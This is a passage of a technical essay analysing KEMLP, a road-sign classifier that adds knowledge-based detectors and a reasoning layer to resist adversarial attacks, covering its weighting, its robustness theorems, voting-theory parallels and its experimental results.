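So once training has set the bias, a missing octagon counts against "stop sign" even though the permissive rule itself adds nothing in that case. The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore matters less than it appears to from the truth table. A permissive detector adds w or 0, and a preventive one adds 0 or −w. The difference between finding the property and not finding it is w in both cases, and a learned bias can make up for the constant gap between the two kinds. In practice, KEMLP's permissive and preventive detectors differ mostly because of the unequal penalties in their training.

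The independence assumption is doubtful for KEMLP because its detectors share a segmentation step and can fail together. Fitting all the weights jointly helps. If two detectors always gave the same output, only the sum of their weights would matter, so their evidence would not be counted twice. However, joint fitting can only adjust for shared errors that occur in the training examples.

### Why clean data is not enough

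The main classifier is almost always right on clean images, so training on them alone gives it a dominant weight. Gürel and colleagues report that this always happened in their task and left the detectors with no real influence. With the figures above, a fooled classifier would contribute −5.1 and an octagon only +3.4, so the stickered sign would still be misclassified. If the classifier made no errors in the training examples, there would be no best weight, because a larger one would always fit slightly better.

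Gürel and colleagues address this by falsifying the main classifier's output at random on a share β of the training examples. They change only the number that the reasoning layer receives, without attacking any images, so that the layer trains on cases in which the classifier is wrong and the detectors are usually right. They describe β as a prior belief about the balance between clean and attacked inputs.

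The direct formula shows roughly how β changes the weights. In the table below, the classifier is 99.38% accurate before falsification, all classes are equally common, and the only detector is the octagon detector, with rates of 60% and 2%. The two middle columns give P(stop sign) when the two models disagree. The last column gives the main classifier's weight in a 12-class system, if each falsified output is equally likely to be any of the eleven wrong classes.

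| β | Main weight, two classes | Classifier: other; detector: octagon | Classifier: stop; detector: none | Main weight, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The detector can correct the fooled classifier at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0. At β = 0.4, the detector also overrules a correct "stop sign" output whenever it fails to find an octagon. This happens with 40% of clean stop signs, so the system would mislabel all of those. In this example, β has to lie between about 0.03 and 0.29 to avoid both problems. Even then, the system mislabels the 2% of other signs in which the detector wrongly finds an octagon. With more detectors, β would not have to be chosen as carefully, because several detectors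 would have to fail together to overrule a correct classifier.

With two classes, the main classifier's weight falls to zero at β = 0.5, because an output that is wrong half the time carries no information. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, and the layer treats the output as evidence for the other class. Gürel and colleagues use a β of 0.8 for some experiments, which would look absurd with two classes but makes more sense with 12. With 12 classes, a classifier that is right 20% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong class at random is still right more often than chance, and its weight stays positive until β reaches about 0.92.

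In this calculation, β affects only the main classifier's weight. Gürel and colleagues describe its effect as forcing the training to give the detectors substantial weights. Both effects probably occur. Each training step is proportional to the layer's error, so if the main classifier already makes nearly every answer right, the detectors' weights hardly change.

### What the falsified outputs leave out

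During training, only the main classifier is attacked. The detectors' outputs all come from unaltered images, so their weights reflect how reliable they are on clean images. Suppose an attack makes the octagon detector find an octagon in 30% of stop signs and 30% of other signs. Its output would no longer help distinguish stop signs from other signs, so its weight should be zero. But the layer would still add 3.4, the weight learned from clean images, whenever the detector found an octagon.

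Random falsification spreads errors over all the wrong classes, but an attacker can push every sign towards the same wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 50". Under such an attack, the layer would give too much weight to the output "Speed Limit 50".

Choosing β is another difficulty. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and reported the best results, which came from β = 0.8 for white-box digital attacks, 0.4 for the stickers, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and ordinary corruptions such as fog. A deployed system would need a single value, chosen before the attack was known. The paper also includes a comparison with β fixed at 0.5.

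According to the direct formula, raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the main classifier's weight in a 12-class system from 3.8 to 1.0. That should change the answer for at least a few clean images. Yet in the paper's results for the L-infinity attacks, clean accuracy is the same to two decimal places at both values for each of seven main networks. Clean accuracy may be that insensitive to β, but it seems more likely that the tables reuse one set of clean figures.

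### Markov logic networks

KEMLP's reasoning layer is a special case of a Markov logic network. The general model starts from a list of statements that can each be true or false, such as "this is a panda" and "this is furry". A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, define the probability of a world for a system of this kind as

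P(t_1, ..., t_L) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of w_f f(t_1, ..., t_L))

where t_1 to t_L are the L statements, and f is 1 if a rule holds in that world and 0 if it doesn't. Each rule has a weight w_f, and Z is now the sum over all possible worlds.

There are two differences from KEMLP. KEMLP treats the detectors' outputs as fixed and calculates only the final answer, whereas a Markov logic network can treat the properties themselves as uncertain. KEMLP's rules also connect one detector to one class, but a Markov logic network allows rules between any statements. CARE, a system for tasks that include recognising 50 kinds of animal, uses three types:

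- Attribute rules connect a class to a property, such as "a raccoon is grey".
- Hierarchy rules connect narrower and broader classes, such as "a big cat is a lion or a tiger".
- Exclusion rules prevent two classes from being true together, such as panda and dolphin.

CARE also uses each model's confidence. A model that gives a statement a probability of z contributes a weight of ln(z / (1 − z)), so that without any rules the final probability would be z. A detector that gives an octagon a probability of 51% would have a weight of 0.04, and one that gives it 99% would have a weight of 4.6, whereas KEMLP's formula counts the two equally.

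In an invented example, one model gives "panda" a probability of 0.60, another gives "furry" 0.10, and the rule "a panda is furry" has a weight of 3. Satisfying the rule multiplies a world's probability by e³ ≈ 20.1 before the division by Z.

| World | From the two models | After the rule | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, furry | 0.06 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Panda, not furry | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
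| Not a panda, furry | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Not a panda, not furry | 0.36 | 7.23 | 0.74 |

The rule lowers the probability of "panda" from 0.60 to 0.18 and raises that of "furry" from 0.10 to 0.21. A class can therefore correct a property as well as the reverse, which is useful if the attack has caused an error in a property detector. But the rule can also spread the classifier's error to the property. If an attacker raises the classifier's confidence in the false "panda" to 0.99, the final probability of "panda" is 0.93 and that of "furry" rises to 0.65, so the classifier's error outweighs the detector that was supposed to correct it.

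The larger drawback is the amount of computation. KEMLP's Z has one term for each possible answer, so two in the stop-sign example and 12 for the full set of signs. For the animals, Zhang and colleagues use 1,590 rules to connect 163 statements: 50 kinds of animal, 85 attributes and 28 broader groups. Without exclusion rules there are 2^163 possible worlds, or about 10^49. Even if exactly one of the 50 animal statements must be true, about 5 × 10^35 remain. No fast exact method is known for Markov logic networks in general.

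Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the rule weights approximately, replacing the probability of a whole world with a product of simpler probabilities, one for each statement given the others that share a rule with it. Each of these involves only two cases, true and false, as in KEMLP's two-class score. They also approximate the answers, using a graph neural network with a node for each statement and a link between statements that occur in the same rule. Training alternates between fitting this network to the current rule weights and updating the weights with the network held fixed. The time to calculate an answer grows in proportion to the number of links, which makes more than a thousand rules manageable.

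The drawback is that the final answer comes from another neural network. People can still read the rules and their weights, but the network only approximates the model they define, and it learns partly from the correct labels, so its answers can differ from those the rules alone would give. KEMLP's simpler design needs no approximation, and anyone with the weights can check its answer by hand.

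## When the combination should beat the classifier alone

Adding detectors to a classifier can correct some of its errors but also introduce new ones. Gürel and colleagues prove two theorems about when the corrections outweigh the new errors. Both theorems apply to tasks with two classes and depend on assumptions that real detectors are likely to meet only in part.

### Weighted robust accuracy

One system may be better on clean images and another under attack. To compare them, Gürel and colleagues combine the two accuracies in a single number. If π is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, then

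weighted robust accuracy = π × robust accuracy + (1 − π) × clean accuracy

Weighted robust accuracy is the expected share of correct answers when a fraction π of the images are attacked. For the stickered stop signs, the KEMLP paper uses π = 0.5. The network alone classifies 100% of the clean signs and 5% of the stickered ones correctly, so its weighted robust accuracy is 52.5%.

The value of π can determine which system has the higher weighted robust accuracy. At an L-infinity budget of 8, the complete KEMLP system gains 28.63 points over the plain network on attacked images and loses 1.10 points on clean ones. It therefore scores higher only if attacked images make up more than about 3.7% of inputs. I'd guess that the share of tampered signs is far lower than that for most road cameras. However, an error under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one, and the measure counts them equally.

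### Two detectors and a fooled classifier

Suppose the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, an extreme case that the KEMLP paper also uses. Suppose also that it is combined with one permissive and one preventive octagon detector. Each detector has a truth rate of 80% and a false rate of 20%, whether or not the image is attacked, and the two err independently.

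Each detector then favours the right class 80% of the time. Suppose the reasoning layer follows the detectors when they agree and the main classifier when they don't.

| Detectors | Share of images | Answer on clean images | Answer on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour the right class | 64% | right | right |
| They disagree | 32% | right | wrong |
| Both favour the wrong class | 4% | wrong | wrong |

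The combination classifies 96% of clean images and 64% of attacked ones correctly. If half the images are attacked, its weighted robust accuracy is 80%, against 50% for the main classifier alone. Compared with the main classifier, it gains 64 points on attacked images and loses 4 on clean ones, so it is more accurate overall whenever more than 1 image in 17 is attacked. Below that share, the best weights would make the combination always follow the main classifier, so the two would be equally accurate.

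### What the theory assumes

The general theory makes four assumptions:

- **Independence:** given the true class and whether the image is attacked, the models err independently of each other.
- **Symmetry:** the main classifier errs equally often on both classes.
- **Optimal weights:** the reasoning layer's weights are the best ones for the actual mix of clean and attacked inputs.
- **Helpful evidence:** on average, the detectors' evidence for the true class outweighs their evidence against it, on clean and attacked images alike.

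The independence assumption applies separately to clean and attacked images, so it can still hold when an attack makes every detector worse at once. But it rules out any other hidden cause, such as blur or a failed preprocessing step, that makes several detectors fail on the same attacked images.

The symmetry assumption mostly simplifies the algebra. It is false for the sticker attack, in which every attacked image is a stop sign. But the bias in the score formula can account for a main classifier whose "stop" output is more reliable than its "other sign" output.

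With optimal weights, the combination can't do worse than the main classifier, because the layer could always give the detectors no weight and copy the main classifier. This holds however poor the detectors are and however their errors are related. The theorems are needed to show that the combination does better, and by how much. But the weights are optimal for only one mix of clean and attacked inputs and one kind of attack. In the two-detector example, a layer tuned for frequent attacks would lose 4 points of accuracy if there were no attacks.

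There is also a gap between the theory and the system that Gürel and colleagues built. Theorem 1 assumes that the layer's probability for each class equals the true probability given all the outputs. Fixed weights can't always achieve this, even with independent errors. The accurate but fragile detector from the earlier comparison shows why. Its truth rate falls from 99% to 10% under attack, and its false rate rises from 1% to 60%. Pair it with the main classifier above and let half the images be attacked:

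- If the main classifier outputs "stop sign", the image is either a clean stop sign or an attacked sign of another kind. Finding an octagon, compared with not finding one, then multiplies the odds of a stop sign by 66.
- If the main classifier outputs "other sign", the same finding multiplies the odds by only 11.

The detector's ideal weight is therefore 4.2 in one case and 2.4 in the other. The KEMLP paper's appendix accounts for this by letting each weight depend on the outputs of other models, but the working system learns a single weight per rule. The problem disappears if each detector's rates are the same on clean and attacked images, which is another reason to want robust detectors.

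### Theorem 1: a limit on the error

Theorem 1 concerns the score in favour of the true class, which we call the margin. This is the score for "stop sign" if the image shows a stop sign, and the negative of that score if it shows another sign. The layer answers correctly whenever the margin is positive.

An error therefore requires the margin to fall from its average to zero or below. That is unlikely if the average is large compared with how far individual outputs can move it. The theorem makes this precise:

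weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − average of exp(−2μ²/v²)

The average covers four cases (clean and attacked images of each class), weighted by how common each case is. In each case, μ is a lower bound on the average margin. A detector's output can move the score by at most its weight, and the main classifier's by at most twice its weight. v² is the sum of the squares of these maximum movements over all the models.

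Each model makes its own contribution to μ. Write α for a detector's truth rate and ε for its false rate. On images of stop signs, a permissive detector contributes

α ln(α_min / ε_max) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α_max) / (1 − ε_min))

Here α is the rate for the given case, clean or attacked, and the minimum and maximum are taken over both cases. The formula gives a better result when the truth rate is high, the false rate is low and the gap between clean and attacked images is small. The next table shows the results for four invented detectors.

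| Detector | Truth rate, clean / attacked | False rate, clean / attacked | Contribution, clean | Contribution, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds few octagons but rarely errs | 60% / 60% | 2% / 2% | +1.68 | +1.68 |
| Slightly worse under attack | 80% / 70% | 10% / 20% | +0.70 | +0.43 |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| Accurate but fragile | 99% / 10% | 1% / 60% | −1.82 | −4.31 |

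The fragile detector lowers the guarantee even on clean images, where it is almost perfect, because the formula assumes the least favourable weight that the detector's rates allow. On attacked images, making up for the fragile detector would take 13 of the detectors that are right 70% of the time.

The theorem as printed requires the detectors' combined contribution to be positive in every case, but the proof also requires the total to stay positive after adding the main classifier's contribution, which can be strongly negative. For example, a two-class classifier with the accuracies of KEMLP's plain network, 99.38% on clean images and 43.13% under attack, contributes −3.0 on attacked images. A detector with rates of 80% and 20% contributes 0.83, so the bound gives no guarantee with fewer than four such detectors.

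Even then the bound is weak. If half the images are attacked, this main classifier has a weighted robust accuracy of 71.3%, and Theorem 1 needs 17 such detectors to guarantee a higher accuracy. Two detectors would be enough if their errors were independent. They would agree on the right class in 64% of images, and the main classifier would decide the 32% on which they disagree, for a weighted robust accuracy of 86.8%.

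### Many equal detectors

Corollary 1 simplifies the theorem to a count of votes. It assumes that every detector has the same truth rate α and false rate ε on both clean and attacked images, with α larger than ε. It also assumes that there are n permissive and n preventive detectors, that the two classes are equally common, and that the main classifier is again always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. The proof also assumes that half the inputs are attacked, although the corollary doesn't list this as a condition.

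The main classifier's weight is then zero, as it was at β = 0.5, and all the detectors have equal weights. For a stop sign, let X be the number of permissive detectors that find an octagon and Y the number of preventive detectors that wrongly find none. The layer is right if X exceeds Y. On average, X is nα and Y is nε, so the right answer leads by n(α − ε) votes.

A standard result, the bounded-differences inequality, limits how often this lead disappears. Suppose a total depends on several independent outputs, and output k can change it by at most c_k. The probability that the total falls at least t below its average is then no more than

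exp(−2t² / sum of c_k²)

Here t is n(α − ε). Each detector can change the lead by one vote, and there are 2n detectors, so the sum of squares is 2n. This gives

error ≤ exp(−2n²(α − ε)² / 2n) = exp(−n(α − ε)²)

Gürel and colleagues give a stronger bound, exp(−2n(α − ε)²), because their proof sets the sum of squares to n instead of 2n. Their bound is too low when n = 100, α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4. It is 0.0003, but the probability that misleading votes outnumber correct ones is about 0.0015. The corrected bound is 0.018, which is above the true value.

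The mistake seems to be confined to the corollary, because Theorem 1 gives the corrected bound when α and ε add up to 1 and the main classifier has no weight. The main conclusion still holds, since the error shrinks exponentially as detectors are added, but the same guarantee takes twice as many detectors. With rates of 80% and 20%, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes 13 detectors of each kind, while the printed formula gives 7.

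In principle, any positive difference between α and ε is enough. But with rates of 51% and 49%, the same guarantee would require more than 11,500 independent detectors of each kind, and I doubt that a road sign has that many separate things to detect.

### Theorem 2: a condition for beating the classifier

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which KEMLP must have a higher weighted robust accuracy than the main classifier. It again assumes n detectors of each kind, but their rates may differ. For clean and attacked images separately, it calculates a combined advantage, γ:

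γ = (a − 1/2 + sum of helpful truth rates − sum of harmful false rates) / (n + 1)

Here a is the main classifier's accuracy on the images in question. For stop signs, the helpful truth rates come from the permissive detectors and the harmful false rates from the preventive ones. For other signs, it is the reverse. The theorem uses the lower of the two classes' γ values.

If A is the main classifier's weighted robust accuracy, KEMLP is better whenever

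γ > √(4 ln(1/(1 − A)) / (n + 1))

for both clean and attacked images.

The proof replaces the learned weights with a simple vote, in which the main classifier and each detector get one vote. The Chernoff bound limits the vote's error rate to at most exp(−(n + 1)γ²/4). If this is lower than the main classifier's error rate, 1 − A, on both clean and attacked images, the vote beats the main classifier. The optimal weights do at least as well as the vote, so they also beat the main classifier.

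This argument also works for fixed weights, since the simple vote uses fixed weights. But it requires the weights that give the fewest errors in the mix, and KEMLP's maximum-likelihood fitting may not find them.

In the earlier example, the detectors have rates of 80% and 20%, and the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. If half the images are attacked, A is 0.5. Attacked images are the harder case, with γ = (0.6n − 0.5) / (n + 1), where n is the number of detectors of each kind. With 10 of each kind, γ is 0.500 and the threshold is 0.502, so the condition just fails. With 11, γ is 0.508 and the threshold is 0.481, so it holds.

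The next table repeats the calculation for other detectors and for a mix in which only a tenth of the images are attacked.

| Truth rate / false rate | Detectors of each kind needed, half attacked | Detectors of each kind needed, a tenth attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 5 | 12 |
| 90% / 10% | 7 | 17 |
| 80% / 20% | 11 | 29 |
| 70% / 30% | 21 | 61 |
| 60% / 40% | 76 | 237 |

Rarer attacks make the condition harder to meet, because the main classifier then makes fewer errors for the combination to correct. If the main classifier never erred, the threshold would be infinite, because no combination could do better.

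In KEMLP's road-sign system, each class has one permissive and one preventive rule. With n = 1 and half the images attacked, the threshold for this main classifier is 1.18. Detectors with rates of 80% and 20% give a γ of 0.05. Even perfect detectors would give only 0.25, so the condition cannot hold in this example.

The combination can still beat the main classifier when this condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-detector example, the combination scores 80% and the main classifier scores 50%. The last step of the proof simplifies the bound, and the tighter version in the KEMLP paper's appendix requires 8 detectors of each kind instead of 11. That is still far more than the two that are enough when we calculate the accuracy directly.

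The theorems also don't cover 12 classes, and Gürel and colleagues don't state or prove a version of either one that does. With 12 classes, the stop-sign class must score higher than each of the other eleven classes, and its lead over each one depends on the permissive and preventive rules of both. For their road-sign system, the theory explains why the design could work but doesn't predict how much the accuracy should rise.

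### What voting theory adds

The argument closely resembles Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors decide independently, a majority of an odd-sized jury is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. Corollary 1 has the same form, with detectors in place of jurors.

Jurors with different abilities shouldn't have equal votes. Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) shows that if the jurors are independent, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the juror's accuracy. The same formula gave the main classifier its weight of 5.1 on clean images.

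When the best juror's weight is larger than all the others' combined, the others can never change the result, so the best rule is to follow that juror alone. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* gives the exact conditions for when this "expert rule" is optimal and when a simple majority is.

Two detectors that are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.8. When they agree, they can overrule a main classifier that is right 90% of the time across the mix (weight 2.2), but not one that is right 95% of the time (weight 2.9). A very accurate main classifier is worth supplementing only if attacks are common enough to lower its accuracy across the mix, or if enough good detectors can outweigh it.

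These weights depend on the decisions being independent. Nitzan and Paroush also identify the best rule for a special class of cases in which the decisions are totally interdependent, in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Ladha (1991) extended the jury theorem to voters who are not independent, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*.

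Kaniovski (2008) proved that, when jurors have equal ability, positive correlation between their votes makes the jury less accurate and negative correlation makes it more accurate. With positive correlation, adding jurors can reduce accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which adding more improves it.

Adding detectors can make the combination less accurate. Suppose half of the attacked images are easy, and every detector gets them right. On the other half, each detector is right only 45% of the time, independently of the others. A single detector is then right on 72.5% of attacked images, a majority vote of three on 71.3%, and a majority vote of very many on barely more than 50%, because extra votes make a wrong majority more likely on the hard images. The detectors' average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether adding more of them will help.

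Correlation also limits how much a large group can smooth out its errors. If every pair of N equally reliable detectors has a correlation of ρ, the average of their outputs varies as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 18 detectors are worth about four independent detectors by this measure, and no number of detectors is worth more than five.

### Detectors that fail together

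KEMLP's detectors share a segmentation step, GrabCut, which is an obvious common cause of error. If GrabCut cuts off the rim or includes part of a wall, all the border detectors receive a bad border, and the symbol detectors may receive a bad symbol too.

Suppose an attack breaks the segmentation on 30% of images, which misleads every detector, and also fools the main classifier on those images. Every model is then wrong on that 30%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 70%, no matter how many detectors there are or how well they work on the other images.

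Assuming that the detectors are independent would hide this limit. If each detector favours the right class 90% of the time when the segmentation works, which it does on 70% of attacked images, and never when it fails, then its truth rate across all attacked images is 0.7 × 90% = 63% and its false rate is 37%. With these rates and 100 detectors of each kind, the corrected bound from Corollary 1 would put the error on attacked images at about 0.1% under independence, when the true error would be at least 30%.

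A failed segmentation may also leave the detectors with nothing to find, which would do less harm than misleading them. In the 12-class system, if no detector found its border or symbol, no permissive rule would apply and every class would break its preventive rule. With equal preventive weights, these penalties would cancel and the main classifier would decide. With unequal weights, the system would favor classes with weak preventive rules. If, with equal weights, the main classifier was still right on 43% of those images, the plain network's accuracy across all images at an L-infinity budget of 8, and the detectors corrected every error on the rest, robust accuracy could reach 83% instead of 70%.

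Adding detectors that use the same segmentation step can't raise the 70% limit, but using different segmentation methods might. Suppose three equal groups of detectors each used a different method, each method failed on 30% of attacked images, and the failures were independent. At least two methods would work on 78.4% of attacked images, so a majority of the groups could be right that often. The gain is modest and requires three times the preprocessing, and a single attack might still break all three methods.

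Besides being linked by segmentation, KEMLP's two octagon networks receive the same border pixels, so a rim too blurred for one is probably difficult for the other. Their votes for or against "stop sign" are therefore among the least likely in the system to be independent, although they count as separate evidence in the theory.

Splitting the detectors into border and symbol groups should make the two groups' errors less closely related under a sticker attack, because stickers on the face of a sign affect only the symbol detectors. An attack that altered every pixel could affect both groups.

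The direct test would be to count how often pairs of detectors fail on the same attacked image, and compare this with the count expected if their failures were independent. Gürel and colleagues don't report such counts, and they show only one example picture for each type of attack, which isn't enough to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 30%.

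## What the road-sign experiments found

The evidence for KEMLP comes mainly from experiments, since the theorems give only limited support. Gürel and colleagues ran 46 attacks and corruptions against seven main classifiers, testing each classifier alone and then combined with the detectors. The combination was more accurate in 313 of the 322 comparisons. Its robustness is much less certain, because none of the attacks directly targeted the detectors.

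### The signs and the classifiers

Gürel and colleagues chose 12 kinds of German road sign that are common and look different from one another: "Stop", "Yield", "Priority Road", "Do Not Enter", "Construction Area", "End of Previous Limitation", "No Vehicles", "Keep Right", "Turn Left Ahead" and the speed limits 20, 50 and 120. The subset has 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images, so one percentage point is about 39 test images. For the sticker attack, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones, which Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for.

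This selection makes the task easier. Six of the 12 kinds have a border that none of the others share, so an accurate border detector is enough to identify them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), which studies another kind of attribute-based classifier, also uses a subset of the German signs and describes each sign by colour, shape, symbol and text. In the full collection, some kinds of sign differ in only one of these attributes, so a single wrong attribute can make the classifier mistake one sign for another. The subset merges eight speed limits into one class, among other changes, and any two of its classes differ in at least three attributes.

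Gürel and colleagues combined the 18 detectors and 24 rules with each of these main classifiers in turn:

- a plain network, trained only on ordinary images
- four adversarially trained networks, with L-infinity budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32
- two networks trained against occluding patches, one with patches of 5 by 5 pixels and one with patches of 7 by 7

The patch training follows DOA, a method Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik published in 2019. For each training image, the method searches for the most harmful place to put a small square, fills the square with noise that raises the network's error, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. The larger patch covers about 5% of a 32-by-32-pixel image.

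### The three attack settings

In the first setting, the attacker uses only the main classifier's gradients. Gürel and colleagues ran the L-infinity attacks for 1,000 steps, which is a thorough attack on that one network.

In the second setting, the attacker has no access to the main classifier and instead attacks a substitute with the same architecture and training data.

In the third setting, the attacker targets a substitute for the whole system. The attacker runs the training images through KEMLP, records its answers, and trains a single network to reproduce them, a procedure called distillation. The attacker then alters images to fool the distilled network.

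Gürel and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the complete system because some of its parts are not differentiable. The third setting comes closest to one, but the distilled network probably learned little about the detectors. It was trained on unaltered images, which KEMLP and the plain network both almost always label correctly. The detectors change the answer mainly when the main classifier is wrong, which is rare on those images. The distilled network also has the main classifier's architecture and no segmentation step. The attack is therefore probably closer to a second attack on the plain network than to an attack on, say, the octagon detector.

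Gürel and colleagues ran 14 attacks in each of the three settings. Four are L-infinity attacks with budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32. The other ten use artificial fog, artificial snow, changes to the compressed JPEG data, striped "Gabor" patterns and elastic warping, each at two strengths. These five types come from a 2019 paper by Kang and colleagues. In all 14 attacks, the attacker optimises the change to cause an error. The sticker attack and three ordinary corruptions that nobody optimises bring the total to 46.

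### The plain network, alone and combined

| Test | β | Plain network alone | Combined with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.2 and 0.8 | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| L-infinity 8, attack on the main classifier | 0.8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| L-infinity 32, attack on the main classifier | 0.8 | 3.63% | 26.13% |
| L-infinity 8, substitute for the whole system | 0.2 | 60.52% | 76.18% |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 0.4 | 5% | 87.5% |

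At a budget of 8, the combination classified 1,113 more attacked images correctly than the plain network, but made 43 more errors on clean images. The reasoning layer has different weights for each value of β, so the "combined" column describes three different systems. The drop from 76.18% to 71.76% between the two attacks at budget 8 therefore does not measure how much weaker the substitute attack is.

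The white-box L-infinity tests all use β = 0.8, so their results are comparable. At budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, the detectors removed 55%, 50%, 41% and 23% of the plain network's errors, after subtracting the new errors they introduced.

Part of that decline probably came from the noise damaging the segmentation or the detectors, even though it was meant for another network. When the budget rose from 16 to 32, the plain network lost about 10 points of accuracy and the combination lost about 23. If the detectors had given the same outputs at both budgets, the combination should have lost little more than the plain network did. It is possible, but less likely, that the main classifier's wrong labels at budget 32 were harder for the rules to contradict. The gap between the detectors' clean and attacked performance was therefore probably not small at this budget.

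The sticker result is the most striking in the table, but it comes from only 40 images, all of stop signs. If the images are independent, 35 correct answers are compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%. A program that always output "Stop" would have scored 100%. The digital stickers also don't reproduce the changes in viewpoint and surroundings that were a large part of the original experiment.

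When an attack badly damages the main classifier, the choice of classifier seems to make little difference to the combined system's results. Under the stronger fog attack in the white-box setting, the seven main classifiers scored between 19.75% and 38.01% alone, and between 61.96% and 66.33% when combined with the detectors. The results with stickers were similar. The plain network and the four adversarially trained ones recognised between 2 and 20 of the 40 signs alone, but 35 or 36 with the detectors. In these tests the detectors seem to determine most of the final answers.

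### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make the network robust without detectors. Against attacks with a budget of 8, the network trained with that budget is exactly as robust as the plain network with detectors, and the one trained with a budget of 16 is slightly more robust. But their clean accuracy is lower, at 93.72% and 84.54%, compared with 98.28% for the plain network with detectors.

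The next table extends this to all four budgets and includes the most robust single network at each. The attacker uses the main classifier's gradients in every row.

| L-infinity budget | Plain network with detectors | Best single network | Its clean accuracy | The same network with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.39% | 87.94% | 97.94% | 92.80% |
| 8 | 71.76% | 71.89% | 84.54% | 85.55% |
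| 16 | 48.89% | 56.22% | 74.74% | 72.02% |
| 32 | 26.13% | 29.04% | 74.74% | 41.90% |

On these figures, the best adversarially trained network is at least as robust as the plain network with detectors at every budget, but its clean accuracy is lower, and much lower at the larger budgets.

The attack on a single network was more severe than the attack on the combination, because it used the gradients of the entire defence rather than those of one model out of 19. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed more often. For a single network, which was attacked for 1,000 steps, that limit is probably fairly close to the true value. An attack on every part of the combination could lower its figure further, but these tests don't indicate by how much.

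The substitute attacks allow a direct comparison, because Gürel and colleagues tested all the models on the same altered images. On these images, adversarial training with a small budget works better than adding detectors. With the whole-system substitute and an attack budget of 8, the network trained with a budget of 4 scores 88.32% without detectors, while the plain network with detectors scores 76.18%. The adversarially trained network scores higher at all four attack budgets and with both substitutes, and its clean accuracy is only 0.34 points lower.

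That comparison favours adversarial training in one respect, because the substitutes resemble the plain network and altered images tend to transfer best between similar networks. It still suggests that someone who expects only small L-infinity changes, and can use only one of the two defences, should start with adversarial training. Adversarial training is also less work, since it needs no rules or additional models.

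The detectors have a clearer advantage against attacks the network was not trained on. In the white-box setting, the plain network with detectors matched or beat each single network on all ten fog, snow, JPEG, Gabor and elastic attacks. Under the stronger fog attack, the four adversarially trained networks scored between 19.75% and 29.50%, while the plain network with detectors scored 62.83%. The same caution about attacking one part applies, but for fog and snow the advantage over the adversarially trained networks also holds on the shared images from both substitutes.

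Patch training is the natural alternative to detectors as a defence against the stickers. Without detectors, the network trained with 5 by 5 patches recognised 36 of the 40 stickered signs, one more than the plain network with detectors. On the same signs without stickers, it recognised 38, while the plain network with detectors recognised all 40. The stickers were Eykholt and colleagues' originals, so they were not designed to attack this network either. The network trained with 7 by 7 patches recognised only 13 stickered signs and 23 clean ones, so patch training is not a dependable defence. With detectors added, both patch-trained networks recognised all 40 signs in both tests.

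Developers can combine the two approaches, and the last column of the table shows the benefit. The combination also improves accuracy on clean images. The network trained with a budget of 32 classifies 74.74% of them correctly alone and 91.46% with detectors. This is perhaps the most secure gain in the study, because a weak attack cannot inflate results on unattacked images. The detectors can recover much of the clean accuracy lost to heavy adversarial training, but not all of it, since the plain network scores 99.38% without them.

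### Small gains and losses

In nine of the 322 comparisons, the detectors made the main classifier less accurate. Four of these involved the networks trained with budgets of 16 and 32, under substitute attacks at a budget of 32. For example, under the attack that used a substitute for the whole system, the accuracy of the network trained with a budget of 32 fell from 66.08% to 65.23%, a difference of 33 images. The largest loss, from 73.20% to 70.47%, was for the network trained with a budget of 16 when the attacker used a substitute for the main classifier.

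The other five cases involve the patch-trained networks under elastic warping. The 5 by 5 version fell from 87.96% to 86.09% in one of them.

All nine losses are under 3 percentage points, and they fit the theory. A main classifier that withstands the attack leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers for mistaken detectors to overrule. A large L-infinity change and a warped outline could plausibly confuse the detectors too. A few of the gains are equally small. Under a substitute attack with a budget of 16, the detectors raised the accuracy of the network trained for that budget from 79.76% to 80.02%, a gain of ten images.

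The gains for the plain network on ordinary corruptions vary widely. The last column below gives the share of images that would need to have a given corruption for the gain to offset the 1.10 points lost on clean images.

| Corruption | Plain network alone | Combined with detectors | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 76.23% | 78.14% | 37% |
| Brightness | 85.52% | 89.58% | 21% |
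| Contrast | 57.61% | 72.43% | 7% |

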